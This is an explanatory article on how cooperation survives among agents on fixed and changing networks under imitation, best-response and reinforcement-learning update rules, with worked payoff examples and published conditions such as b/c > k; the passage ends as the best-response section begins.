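# Cooperation on changing networks: how imitation, best response and reinforcement learning shape it

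## What game do the agents play, and how do they learn on a network?

Cooperation on changing networks is a topic in evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviours spread through a population when the more successful ones become more common. In the models, agents on a network repeatedly choose whether to help the agents they have ties to. An agent may stand for an animal, a person, a firm or a computer program. Helping is a loss to the helper, and a free rider gets help without taking that loss, so it is not obvious why cooperation should last.

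The modern work goes back to 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May put the players of a prisoner's dilemma on a square grid. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, recount how cooperators on that grid survived in clusters, at payoffs that would have led everyone to defect in a population without a grid. Cooperators survive because they mostly meet other cooperators, an effect usually called network reciprocity. Later models gave conflicting results about how general the effect is. Much of the conflict came from differences in the game or in how agents revise their choices, so both need exact definitions here.

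### The games

A prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which defecting always pays the individual more, yet both players do better if both cooperate. Its simplest version is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c; a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player earns:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
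|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Defecting saves 1 in either column. Two players who both reason this way get 0 each, when they could have had 2.

The four payoffs are known as R (the reward for mutual cooperation), S (the "sucker's" payoff of a lone cooperator), T (the temptation, earned by a lone defector) and P (the punishment for mutual defection). Subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P makes games easier to compare, because it sets R = 1 and P = 0 and leaves only S and T free. The example above becomes T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. Every donation game has T = b/(b − c) and S = −c/(b − c), which add up to 1, so all donation games lie on one line. The rescaling is harmless for most update rules as long as all agents have the same number of ties. Otherwise, adding a constant to every payoff favours agents with many ties, who collect the constant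 more often.

Each pair (T, S) is now a point on a plane with four quadrants. If T is above 1, a player does better by defecting on a cooperator than by cooperating with one. If S is below 0, cooperating with a defector is worse than defecting too. The prisoner's dilemma has both of these tensions, which Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) describe as greed and fear in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*.

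The stag hunt has only the fear. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each wants to do whatever the other does. The snowdrift game has only the greed. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each would like the other to shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the remaining quadrant, the harmony game, there is no dilemma because each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

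### What happens without a network

The baseline for everything that follows is the well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let x be the share of cooperators, f_C the average payoff of a cooperator and f_D that of a defector. The replicator equation describes how x changes:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

Cooperators spread when they earn more than defectors and shrink when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either type is rare. In normalised payoffs a cooperator earns 1 from the share x of encounters and S from the rest, while a defector earns T from the share x and nothing otherwise, so

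f_C − f_D = x(1 − T) + (1 − x)S

The signs of 1 − T and S settle the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma both are negative, and cooperators lose ground at every x. In harmony both are positive. In the stag hunt and the snowdrift game they have opposite signs, and the difference vanishes at x_e = S/(S + T − 1), a formula that Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, give together with the long-run outcomes:

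| Game | Quadrant | Example | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > 1, S < 0 | T = 1.5, S = −0.5 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | T < 1, S < 0 | T = 0.75, S = −0.25 | 1 from a start above x_e = 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Snowdrift | T > 1, S > 0 | T = 5/3, S = 1/3 | x_e = 1/3 from any mixed start |
| Harmony | T < 1, S > 0 | T = 0.5, S = 0.5 | 1 |

In the donation game, selection always favours the behaviour with the higher payoff, yet it lowers everyone's payoff over time. With the original payoffs, a cooperator earns 3x − 1 and a defector earns 3x, where x is the fraction of cooperators. The gap is 1 at every x, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks at a constant exponential rate. A population that starts with 99 cooperators for every defector has 99 defectors for every cooperator after about 9.2 units of time. The average payoff is 2x, so it falls from 1.98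 to 0.02.

Roca and colleagues' review lists what the derivation assumes: an infinite population, random encounters, no mutation, and growth in proportion to payoff differences. A network removes the random encounters. Suppose a cooperator's partners cooperate with probability p_C and a defector's partners with probability p_D. Per encounter the cooperator earns b·p_C − c and the defector b·p_D, so cooperators come out ahead when

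b(p_C − p_D) > c

The difference p_C − p_D measures assortment, which is how much more often cooperators interact with cooperators than defectors do. In a well-mixed population the difference is zero, so the condition can never hold. With b = 3 and c = 1, the difference must be greater than one third for the condition to hold. A network can create assortment, but is not guaranteed to.

### Networks

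A network is a set of nodes, here the agents, with ties between them. An agent's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. In the standard model, an agent takes the same action towards all its neighbours in each round and adds up the payoffs, so a cooperator with ten ties incurs the cost of cooperating ten times. Santos and colleagues cite average degrees from 2 to 170 in real networks, with about 4 co-authors per mathematician, 15 per biologist and 30 fellow actors per film actor.

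The clustering coefficient measures how often an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. An agent with k neighbours has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of neighbours, and its coefficient is the fraction of those pairs that have a tie. The network's coefficient is the average over all agents. On a square grid where each agent has ties to the agents on the four nearest squares, no two of its neighbours have a tie, so the coefficient is zero. If each agent also has ties to the agents on the four diagonal squares, 12 of the 28 pairs have a tie and the coefficient is 0.43. Clustering matters because cooperators in a cluster need to share neighbours, at least on grids like these.

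Modellers mostly use a few standard kinds of network. In a regular network, such as the grids just described, every agent has the same degree. In a classic random network, each pair of agents has the same probability p of being tied. The clustering coefficient is therefore also p, as *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* explains. With 1,000 agents and an average degree of 8, p is about 0.008, and most real networks are far more clustered. A hybrid kind has random ties but gives every agent the same degree. Roca and colleagues use it in their review to separate the effect of having few neighbours from that of clustering.

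In a scale-free network, the fraction of agents with degree k falls as a power law, k^−α, often with α between 2 and 3. Most agents have few ties, and a few hubs have very many. Newman's *The structure and function of complex networks* shows that the largest degree grows roughly as n^(1/(α − 1)), where n is the number of agents. For 10,000 agents and α = 2.5, the largest degree is on the order of 460. In a classic random network of the same size with average degree 8, it would seldom be much more than 20.

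Researchers disagree about how common scale-free networks are. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) fitted power laws to the degree distributions of many real networks, compared them with alternatives such as the log-normal, and concluded that scale-free structure is not universal. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) replied in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* that real data never follow a pure power law, and that scale-free networks are not so rare if the definition requires a power law only in the tail. The dispute probably matters less for cooperation than it seems, because the models depend on hubs, and a network with a log-normal degree distribution can have hubs too. But connections in a scale-free network are very unequally distributed, so it would be rash to apply numbers from simulations on one to a school class or an office.

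### Three ways to learn

An update rule is the procedure an agent uses to revise its action. Most rules in this literature fall into three families, which differ in what an agent has to observe.

Under imitation, an agent is more likely to copy a neighbour with a higher payoff. It needs to see its neighbours' actions and payoffs, but it doesn't need to understand the game.

Under myopic best response, an agent picks the action that would give it the highest payoff against its neighbours' last actions. It does not consider its neighbours' payoffs, but it must know the payoff table and be able to work out the payoffs of actions it did not take. The rule is called "myopic" because the agent ignores how its neighbours will react.

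Under reinforcement learning, an agent repeats actions that have brought it reward. In the simplest version, it observes only its own actions and rewards. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) points out that many models also let the learner base its choice on a "state", which can include its neighbours' recent actions. Even then, the learner judges an action by its own reward.

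These rules can lead to different choices in the same situation. Suppose Anna plays the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 on a network where everyone has four neighbours. She defects, as do three of her neighbours, who earn nothing. Her fourth neighbour, Ben, cooperates, so Anna earns 3. Ben's three other neighbours all cooperate, so his payoff is 9 − 4 = 5. If Anna imitates, she is drawn towards cooperation because Ben is the most successful person she can see. If she best-responds, she goes on defecting because cooperating would have earned her 3 − 4 = −1. If she learns by reinforcement, her choice depends on her past. Cooperation may still look good to her if she once earned 8 by cooperating among four cooperators, but not if she only ever tried it among defectors.

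In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) make a similar distinction. They call a rule extrinsic if agents compare their payoffs with others', and intrinsic if an agent compares its payoff with what it could have earned itself or with a level it aspires to. Imitation is extrinsic, while best response and reinforcement learning fit naturally in the intrinsic category. They prove that in a well-mixed population, if every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever both are present, and random switches favour neither action, then a broad class of extrinsic rules, including the standard ones, cannot keep the long-run share of cooperators above one half.

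The limit applies even where cooperating is in everyone's own interest. Suppose four people can each pay 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by 5 and split equally. Each contribution returns 1.25 to the person who made it, so contributing is profitable. But a defector gets the same share without paying in and always earns 1 more than a contributor, so imitators copy the defector. Foster and colleagues found that intrinsic rules can exceed the limit in such games. A network can also help imitators exceed it, because a cooperator on a network can earn more than a defector, as Ben did compared with Anna.

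The families also differ in whether they can bring back an action that has died out. Imitation can only spread actions that somebody is already using, so a finite population that reaches full cooperation or full defection stays there. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, calls such rules non-innovative. Best response is innovative, since an agent considers every available action, including those nobody is using. If everyone defects in a snowdrift game, the best reply is to cooperate, so cooperation returns at once. It does not return in a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating is never the best reply. Reinforcement learners can rediscover a lost action as long as they sometimes try actions at random.

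*Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) summarises earlier results for well-mixed populations. Standard imitation always eliminates a strategy that is worse than some other strategy in every situation. Innovative rules can let such a strategy survive because they give rare strategies an advantage, though best response is a notable exception and does eliminate it. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a strategy of this kind, so in theory neither standard imitators nor best responders will sustain it without some structure in who meets whom.

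None of this shows which learning rule best describes people. Most models have used imitation, but Zheng and colleagues note that people often respond to what others do rather than to what others earn, perhaps because earnings are harder to see.

### When the ties change as well

Agents on a fixed network revise only their actions, while on a changing network their ties change too. It matters a great deal whether this rewiring depends on how the agents behave. If it does, as when someone drops a partner who defected, it is called endogenous, and otherwise it is exogenous. Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023), in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, give the seasons and moves between cities as examples of exogenous change. Moving for a job is a choice, but the resulting change of neighbours is still exogenous if cooperators and defectors are equally likely to move.

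Su and colleagues remark that the spread of cooperation is unsurprising if cooperators can seek each other out and leave defectors behind. Random reshuffling seems more likely to break up clusters of cooperators, so any benefit to cooperation from it would need another explanation.

The speed of rewiring also matters. Santos and colleagues define it as W, the typical time between strategy updates divided by the typical time between tie updates. When W = 0, the network is fixed. When W = 4, agents update ties four times as often as strategies, so an agent tied to a defector has a fair chance of cutting that tie before it next updates its strategy.

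### Measuring success

The most common measure is the share of cooperators after a simulation settles. In their review, Roca and colleagues run 10,000 agents for 10,000 time steps, average the share over the last 1,000 steps, and repeat the simulation 100 times. For some of their results, Santos and colleagues instead report the fraction of runs that end in full cooperation. The two measures are easy to confuse because a value of 0.5 can mean either that cooperators and defectors coexist or that half of the runs ended with no cooperators.

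Average payoff is a separate measure from the share of cooperators. In a donation game where everyone has the same degree, it adds no information, because each cooperator creates the same surplus of b − c per tie. When degrees are unequal, the two measures can differ sharply. Consider a star in which one hub is tied to nine agents who have no other ties, again with b = 3 and c = 1. The ten agents earn 18 in total if only the hub cooperates but 2 if only one outer agent does, although the share of cooperators is one in ten in both cases. The measures can also diverge on changing networks, because agents who cut ties without replacing them can end up cooperating with hardly anyone.

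Mathematicians tend to use the fixation probability, the chance that one mutant's strategy eventually takes over the population. This probability is ρ_C for a single cooperator among defectors and ρ_D for a single defector among cooperators. If payoffs had no effect on copying, a mutant at a random position among N agents would take over with probability 1/N. Su and colleagues count cooperation as favoured when ρ_C > ρ_D.

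The calculation assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs have only a small effect on who is copied. An agent with payoff u gets weight 1 + δu when a neighbour chooses whom to copy, and δ is tiny. With δ = 0.01, Ben's payoff of 5 and Anna's of 3 give weights of 1.05 and 1.03. The assumption makes the problem solvable on almost any network, but it limits what "favoured" means. Suppose that among 100 agents ρ_C is 1.1 per cent and ρ_D is 0.9 per cent. Cooperation is favoured, although it still dies out about 99 times in 100 when it starts with a single cooperator. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, the population occasionally switches between full cooperation and full defection, and spends 1.1/(1.1 + 0.9), or 55 per cent, of its time cooperating. A simulation with strong selection can give a share near 0 or near 1 on the same network without contradicting this result.

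## How do cooperators survive when agents imitate their neighbours?

Copying makes neighbours alike, so imitators on a fixed network form patches of cooperators and patches of defectors even if they ignore payoffs. An agent deep inside a patch of cooperators gets help from all its neighbours. At the edge of the patch, cooperators and defectors can see what the others earn, and small differences in how agents copy there strongly affect what happens to the patch.

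### Four imitation rules

In the formulas below, π_i is agent i's total payoff from one round with all its neighbours.

Unconditional imitation is the simplest rule and the one that Nowak and May used. Agent i takes the action of whichever neighbour earned most, provided that neighbour earned more than i did:

new action of i = action of the agent with the highest π among i and its neighbours

Chance plays no part in it. Under the replicator rule, by contrast, agent i looks at one random neighbour j and copies it with probability

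(π_j − π_i)/Φ if π_j > π_i, and 0 otherwise

The constant Φ keeps the probability between 0 and 1. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) set it to k[max(1, T) − min(0, S)] when everyone has k neighbours. This rule reproduces the replicator equation in a large well-mixed population, so any deviation from that equation on a network must come from the network.

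The Fermi rule also starts from one random neighbour, but the probability of copying is

1/(1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i)))

Here β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 the agent copies a neighbour with probability 1/2, regardless of earnings. At high β it almost always copies a neighbour who earns more and almost never copies one who earns less.

Death-birth updating comes from biology. A random agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with their offspring. In social terms, a random agent i drops its action and copies neighbour j with probability

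F_j / (sum of F over all of i's neighbours), where F_j = 1 + δπ_j

The agent's own payoff has no influence on what it does next, which will turn out to be important.

### A straight border

Suppose agents on a square lattice with k = 4 play a prisoner's dilemma with S = −0.2 and T = 1.3. Everyone to the left of a straight vertical border cooperates and everyone to the right defects. A cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, so it earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. The defector facing it has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1.3. Further from the border, cooperators earn 4 and defectors earn 0.

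Under unconditional imitation, every border defector copies the cooperator it faces, so the border moves one column to the right each round. A best responder in the same place would keep defecting. A lone cooperator among defectors earns 4 × (−0.2) = −0.8 while its neighbours earn 1.3 each, so it defects in the next round. A square block of four cooperators is large enough to grow, because each has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6.

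The other rules give the border agents these chances of switching each time they update:

| Rule | Border defector becomes a cooperator | Border cooperator becomes a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional imitation | 100% | 0% |
| Replicator rule | 6.25% | 0% |
| Fermi rule, β = 1 | 20.4% | 4.6% |
| Death-birth updating, δ = 0.01 | 25.4% | 24.7% |

All four rules favour the cooperators at this border, but they differ in more than speed. Under a rule with chance in it, the border does not stay straight. Suppose a single border defector switches under the replicator rule. The new cooperator sticks out into defector territory, with one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones, and earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The defectors on either side of it each touch two cooperators and earn 2.6. If nobody else switches, the new cooperator has a 22 per cent chance of switching back in the next round, compared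 with the 6 per cent chance it had of becoming a cooperator. Under unconditional imitation it would remain a cooperator, because the cooperator behind it now earns 4, more than anyone else it can see.

EvoLudo, a website with interactive simulations of such games, also describes how clusters of cooperators can expand along straight boundaries but are vulnerable along rugged ones and at corners.

### Nowak and May's grid

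Nowak and May gave each agent eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and had all agents update at the same time by unconditional imitation. The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation, between 1 and 2 for defecting against a cooperator, and zero or close to zero for the other two outcomes.

Cooperators survived over much of that range. According to *game theory spatial PD*, a summary of the model on GitHub, clusters of cooperators can grow while T is below 2, and clusters of defectors grow at their corners once T is above 1.8. Between these thresholds, both kinds of cluster can grow into each other and the pattern never settles, but the share of cooperators stays near 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.318. The thresholds follow from the same arithmetic as before if each agent also plays one game against itself. A cooperator on a straight border then earns 6 and the defector facing it earns 3T,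 so their payoffs are equal at T = 2. A defector at the corner of a cluster touches five cooperators and earns 5T, while a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 9, so their payoffs are equal at T = 1.8.

The game was mild for cooperators. With S = 0, a cooperator loses nothing by meeting a defector, so agents have a reason to defect out of greed but not out of fear. This puts the game on the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected in 1993 that, at one value of T, cooperation vanished when agents updated one at a time instead of all together. Roca and colleagues repeated the comparison across all four types of game and found that the timing of updates seldom matters. Under unconditional imitation, the important differences occur mainly in a small part of the snowdrift quadrant, close to the game Huberman and Glance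 used.

### Why the benefit must exceed k times the cost

Simulations of this kind show what happens for particular payoffs. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found a general condition for the donation game. Under death-birth updating, with weak selection and a population much larger than k, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k

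The reason is easiest to see on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours. Suppose one stretch of the ring cooperates and the rest defects. A cooperator on the border earns b − 2c, and one further in earns 2b − 2c. A defector on the border earns b, and one further away earns 0. The border moves only when an agent next to it updates. The border defector chooses between copying a cooperator who earns b − 2c and a defector who earns 0. The border cooperator chooses between copying a cooperator who earns 2b − 2c and a defector who earns b. In both cases, the cooperating neighbour earns more exactly when b > 2c.

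With more than two neighbours, clusters break into pieces and their geometry becomes hard to analyse. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore used pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours match and ignores larger patterns. Let p_C be the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates and p_D the same probability for a defector's neighbour, as in the assortment condition b(p_C − p_D) > c. Under weak selection, copying shuffles actions locally much faster than payoffs change the overall share of cooperators, so one can find the local pattern by ignoring payoffs and counting ties between two cooperators.

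A defector who becomes a cooperator must have copied a cooperator. It therefore gains one such tie for certain, plus one for each cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours. A cooperator who becomes a defector must have copied a defector, so it loses a tie for each cooperator among the other k − 1. Without payoffs the two kinds of switch are equally common, and the number of ties is steady when

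1 + (k − 1)p_D = (k − 1)p_C

When each agent has k neighbours, a cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among k − 1 neighbours than a defector does. For example, if k = 4 and 10 per cent of agents cooperate, the probability that a given neighbour cooperates is p_C = 0.4 for a cooperator and p_D = 0.067 for a defector. A cooperator therefore has an average of 1.2 cooperators among three neighbours, compared with 0.2 for a defector.

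When a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place, both are neighbours of that place, so they received the same amount from its last occupant and that amount cancels out. The cooperator receives b from one more of its remaining neighbours than the defector does, but loses c on each of its k ties. Its advantage is b − kc, which is positive if b/c > k.

This condition is slightly stricter than the assortment condition. Since p_C − p_D = 1/(k − 1), cooperators earn more than defectors on average when b/c > k − 1. With k = 4, b = 3.5 and c = 1, cooperators have the higher average payoff across the network, but selection still works against them. This is because they need to earn more than the agents they compete with, who are close by and benefit from some of the same cooperators.

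Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule b/c > k with a million simulation runs for each setting, on networks of 100 and 500 agents. It fitted well on rings, lattices and random networks, and slightly less well on scale-free ones. In general, the condition seemed necessary but not quite sufficient. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) later proved the rule rigorously for networks where every agent has the same number of neighbours.

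### Who competes with whom

The rule depends on updating agents ignoring their own payoffs. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that the threshold rises to b/c > k + 2 if an agent can also keep its action, with its own payoff counting as much as a neighbour's. A defector at the edge of a cluster earns a high payoff, which now makes it more likely to keep defecting. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, varied the weight that agents give to their own payoff. Under weak selection, more weight always made cooperation harder, and beyond a tipping point no benefit was large enough to support it.

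Birth-death updating removes the effect. The order is reversed, so an agent first reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. On the ring, the border can then move only if one of the two border agents replaces the other. The cooperator has b − 2c and the defector has b, so the defector always has the better chance. With k neighbours, the cooperator still has one more cooperator than the defector does among their other k − 1 neighbours. But the defector also gets b from the cooperator itself, which makes up for the difference. Both receive the same help, but only the cooperator gives up kc by helping, so its payoff is lower by kc whatever the size of b.

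The Fermi rule has the same problem when selection is weak, since it also compares two neighbours. Roca and colleagues point out that under this kind of pairwise comparison, the theory predicts that cooperation will not survive in any prisoner's dilemma on a random network where every agent has the same number of neighbours. Ohtsuki's rule therefore depends on a particular way of copying, and applying it to people requires knowing whether they copy that way.

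Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, extend the death-birth result beyond the donation game. In a large population where everyone has k neighbours, a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a single defector if

(T − 1) + (−S) < 2/(k − 1)

The left side is the sum of greed and fear. For a donation game, the condition becomes b/c > k. Pi and colleagues also let outside factors, such as the seasons, change the game between two neighbours over time, and found that only the average of greed plus fear matters. With k = 4, this average must be below 2/3. A donation game with b/c = 3 has a sum of 1, which is too high for selection to favour cooperation. A game with b/c = 11 has a sum of 0.2. If agents spend half their time playing each game, the average is 0.6 and selection favours cooperation.

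Written this way, the condition is easy to compare with the straight border under unconditional imitation. If each border agent has m ties across the border, the cooperator earns (k − m) + mS and the defector earns mT:

| Neighbours (k) | Ties across the border (m) | Straight border advances under unconditional imitation if | Weak selection with death-birth updating favours cooperation if |
|---|---|---|---|
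| 4 | 1 | T − S < 3, or b/c > 2 | T − S < 5/3, or b/c > 4 |
| 6 | 2 | T − S < 2, or b/c > 3 | T − S < 7/5, or b/c > 6 |
| 8 | 3 | T − S < 5/3, or b/c > 4 | T − S < 9/7, or b/c > 8 |

On these lattices, cooperation needs half as much benefit under the deterministic rule, but the two columns measure different things. A cluster that grows along its straight edges can still fail at its corners. On the lattice with four neighbours, the outcome must often depend on the corners, because T − S is below 3 in every prisoner's dilemma with T < 2 and S > −1.

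### An exact condition for any network

Pair approximation works best when everyone has the same degree and the network has few short loops. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) found an exact condition for any network without this approximation, again under weak selection and death-birth updating. Their set-up differs mainly in that an agent's payoff is the average over its neighbours instead of the sum.

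Their method follows actions backwards in time. If payoffs have no influence, each agent got its action from a random neighbour, who had got it from a random neighbour earlier on. Traced backwards, an action takes a random walk over the network. When the walks from two agents meet, they have reached a common ancestor, and the two agents share its action unless a mutation has happened since. The expected time until the walks from i and j meet is the coalescence time τ_ij. It is 0 if i and j are the same agent, and otherwise

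τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_l (p_il τ_lj + p_jl τ_il)

where p_il is the probability that a walk at i steps to l. There is one such equation for every pair of agents, and they are all linear, so a computer can solve them quickly.

Allen and colleagues prove that τ_ij is also the expected total time for which i and j take different actions before one action takes over. Let t_n be the average coalescence time between the two ends of a random walk of n steps. A cooperator's rivals for an empty place are two steps away from it, and the rivals' neighbours are three steps away. The cooperator pays the cost for longer than its rivals do, by t₂. But its neighbours cooperate for longer than its rivals' neighbours do, by t₃ − t₁. Cooperation is favoured if b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂, so when t₃ is greater than t₁ the critical ratio is

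(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁)

On a network of N agents who all have k neighbours, t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N − 3 + N/k. The last term reflects the 1/k chance that a walk returns to its start on the second step. Putting these values into the formula gives

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

With N = 100 and k = 4, the critical ratio is 98/23, or about 4.26, instead of 4. With k = 10, it is 12.25. If everyone has ties to half the population or more, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

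The condition also applies to networks for which b/c > k is badly wrong. In a star, the average degree is just under 2, but selection never favours cooperation. A walk on a star alternates between the hub and the outer agents, so one step and three steps lead to the same places. This makes t₃ equal to t₁, so the critical ratio is infinite. Joining two large stars with a single tie between their hubs lowers the ratio to 5/2, while a tie between two outer agents lowers it to 3.

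Allen and colleagues calculated the critical ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. In 71 per cent of them, a large enough benefit could make selection favour cooperation, and in all of these the critical ratio was above the average degree. More ties generally made cooperation harder, but some networks with identical lists of degrees had different critical ratios.

Strong ties between pairs help cooperators most. Suppose everyone has one partner with a tie of weight w and four neighbours with ties of weight 1, and a tie's weight determines both how much the game counts and how likely that neighbour is to be copied. In a large population, the critical ratio is (w + 4)²/(w² + 4), which is 5 if all ties are equal and 1.9 if w = 10. An agent with many acquaintances and one close partner may therefore be in a better position than its degree suggests. Allen, Lippner and Nowak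 (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, express this idea as an "effective degree" for networks where every agent has the same total weight of ties.

The formula is this general only because it assumes weak selection. In simulations on four networks, it remained accurate when cooperating reduced an agent's fitness by 2.5 per cent. No efficient general method exists for selection of any strength unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

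### Hubs

Cooperators can benefit when some agents have many more neighbours than others and selection is strong, meaning that payoffs strongly affect copying. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco argued this for scale-free networks in 2005, and Santos and colleagues summarise the later evidence as showing a significant increase in the survival of cooperation under strong selection.

The explanation is that neighbours copy a successful hub, which changes the hub's own payoff. Let b = 3 and c = 1, and compare two hubs, one cooperating and one defecting, each with 20 neighbours, half of whom cooperate. The cooperating hub earns 30 − 20 = 10 and the defecting hub earns 30. Their neighbours have four ties each, also split evenly, so they earn 2 if they cooperate and 6 if they defect. Both hubs earn more than their neighbours, so the neighbours have reason to copy them. As they do, the defecting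 hub's payoff falls towards 0 because its neighbours stop cooperating, while the cooperating hub's payoff rises towards 40. If the two hubs have a tie, the defecting hub will eventually see that the cooperating one earns much more and may switch to cooperation, leading its neighbours to do the same.

The advantage that hubs give cooperators depends on hubs being richer because they have more ties. If agents compare average payoffs per tie, the cooperating hub's payoff of 40 becomes 2, the same as for a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours. The hub then loses its special influence, so dividing payoffs by degree weakens the effect. Neither total nor average payoff is the right measure in every case. A trader with many customers may well be richer than one with few, but someone who spreads a fixed amount of time over many friends need not be better off than someone with few friends.

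Roca and colleagues argue that the mechanism also needs S to be above 0 to work reliably, because then each additional neighbour adds to a cooperator's payoff whatever that neighbour does. In the example, a cooperating hub does well only if more than a third of its neighbours cooperate, and with none it would earn −20. Consistent with their argument, moving from equal degrees to a scale-free network in their simulations clearly raised cooperation in snowdrift games but had much less effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Under unconditional imitation, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was highest on classic random networks, whose degrees vary only moderately, and scale-free networks reduced cooperation in stag hunts. The network's influence also faded as selection became weaker. These results therefore don't conflict with those of Allen and colleagues, who studied weak selection and found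 that none of their 1.3 million random networks had a positive critical ratio below its average degree.

### How far the results depend on the rule

Researchers could easily reach opposite conclusions from models that looked alike, because there were so many combinations of game, network and rule. Roca and colleagues compared these combinations on equal terms by running each of 1,681 games, spaced in a grid across the T–S plane, on lattices with four, six and eight neighbours and on random networks with the same degrees.

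In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose substantially only under unconditional imitation, and most on the lattices with six and eight neighbours, which are highly clustered. Under the replicator rule, the same lattices made almost no difference. The rule b/c > k is compatible with this finding, but the corresponding condition on greed and fear holds in only part of the prisoner's dilemma quadrant. If T runs from 1 to 2 and S from −1 to 0, that part is 22 per cent with four neighbours and only about 4 per cent with eight.

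In 2002, Christoph Hauert surveyed the same plane and concluded that lattices help cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma under almost any update rule. Roca and colleagues attribute his conclusion to simulations that stopped too soon. Hauert ran a 51 by 51 grid of agents for 48 steps, but they found that populations of that size need well over 1,000 steps to settle when the update rule involves chance. This is a strong objection, because clusters near the threshold can grow or shrink very slowly.

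The choice of rule also explains a dispute about the snowdrift game. Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli reported in 1996 that a lattice promotes cooperation in an equivalent game, while Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that a lattice often reduces it. The earlier model used unconditional imitation, in which agents copy their best neighbour. The later one used the replicator rule, in which they copy a random neighbour with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Roca and colleagues simulated both rules on a lattice with eight neighbours. In snowdrift games with S = 2 − T, the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population is also 2 − T. On the lattice, cooperation was above this level for low T and below it for high T under both rules, but the change came at T ≈ 1.7 under unconditional imitation and at T ≈ 1.15 under the replicator rule. At T = 1.5, the lattice therefore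 raises cooperation above one half under unconditional imitation and lowers it below one half under the replicator rule.

In a snowdrift game, bringing cooperators together can reduce their number, because an agent gains more by defecting when it has more cooperators around it. When a few cooperators gather, neighbouring defectors do better than they do, and cooperators at the edge switch to defecting. Clusters break up early, and the population settles with fewer cooperators than it would have without a network.

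The same crowding helps cooperators in a stag hunt. Cooperating gives an agent the higher payoff there once enough of its neighbours cooperate, and the share of cooperators among its neighbours can be well above the share in the population. Roca and colleagues show this for T = 0.65 and S = −0.65, a game in which a well-mixed population needs more than 65 per cent cooperators at the start to reach full cooperation. On a lattice where each agent has eight neighbours, agents using the replicator rule reached full cooperation from 50 per cent. Scattered cooperators disappeared first. Those who happened to start close together converted the defectors around them, and because neighbours on this lattice share neighbours, each convert already had several cooperators next to it. Under unconditional imitation, the population reached full cooperation when only one third cooperated at the start. The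 stag hunt is the only one of the three dilemmas in which lattices with this kind of clustering promoted cooperation under every imitation rule that Roca and colleagues tried, though the effect was weak under some of them.

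## What happens when agents choose the best response instead?

A myopic best responder considers only what its neighbours did in the last round, not what they earned. Suppose n of its k neighbours cooperated. In normalised payoffs, cooperating would earn n + (k − n)S and defecting would earn nT, so the agent cooperates only if

n(1 − T) + (k − n)S > 0

In a prisoner's dilemma, 1 − T and S are both negative, so the condition fails for every n and k. On any fixed network, each agent defects the first time it updates and never goes back. At the straight border with T = 1.3 and S = −0.2, the cooperator who earns 2.8 would earn 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 by defecting. A cooperator deep inside the cluster would gain slightly more, earning 5.2 instead of 4. Clusters therefore do not protect cooperation here, although they can among imitators.

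In the other two dilemmas, the best response depends on what the neighbours do. The condition becomes n/k > x_e in a stag hunt and n/k < x_e in a snowdrift game, where x_e = S/(S + T − 1) as before. Each agent applies the threshold for a well-mixed population to its own neighbours.

### How much the network matters

Roca and colleagues tested best response on lattices, random networks with equal and unequal degrees, small-world networks and two kinds of scale-free network, with a complete network as the baseline. In each round, every agent updated with probability 0.1. If all agents update at once, a population can alternate between full cooperation and full defection, which is an artefact of the timing.

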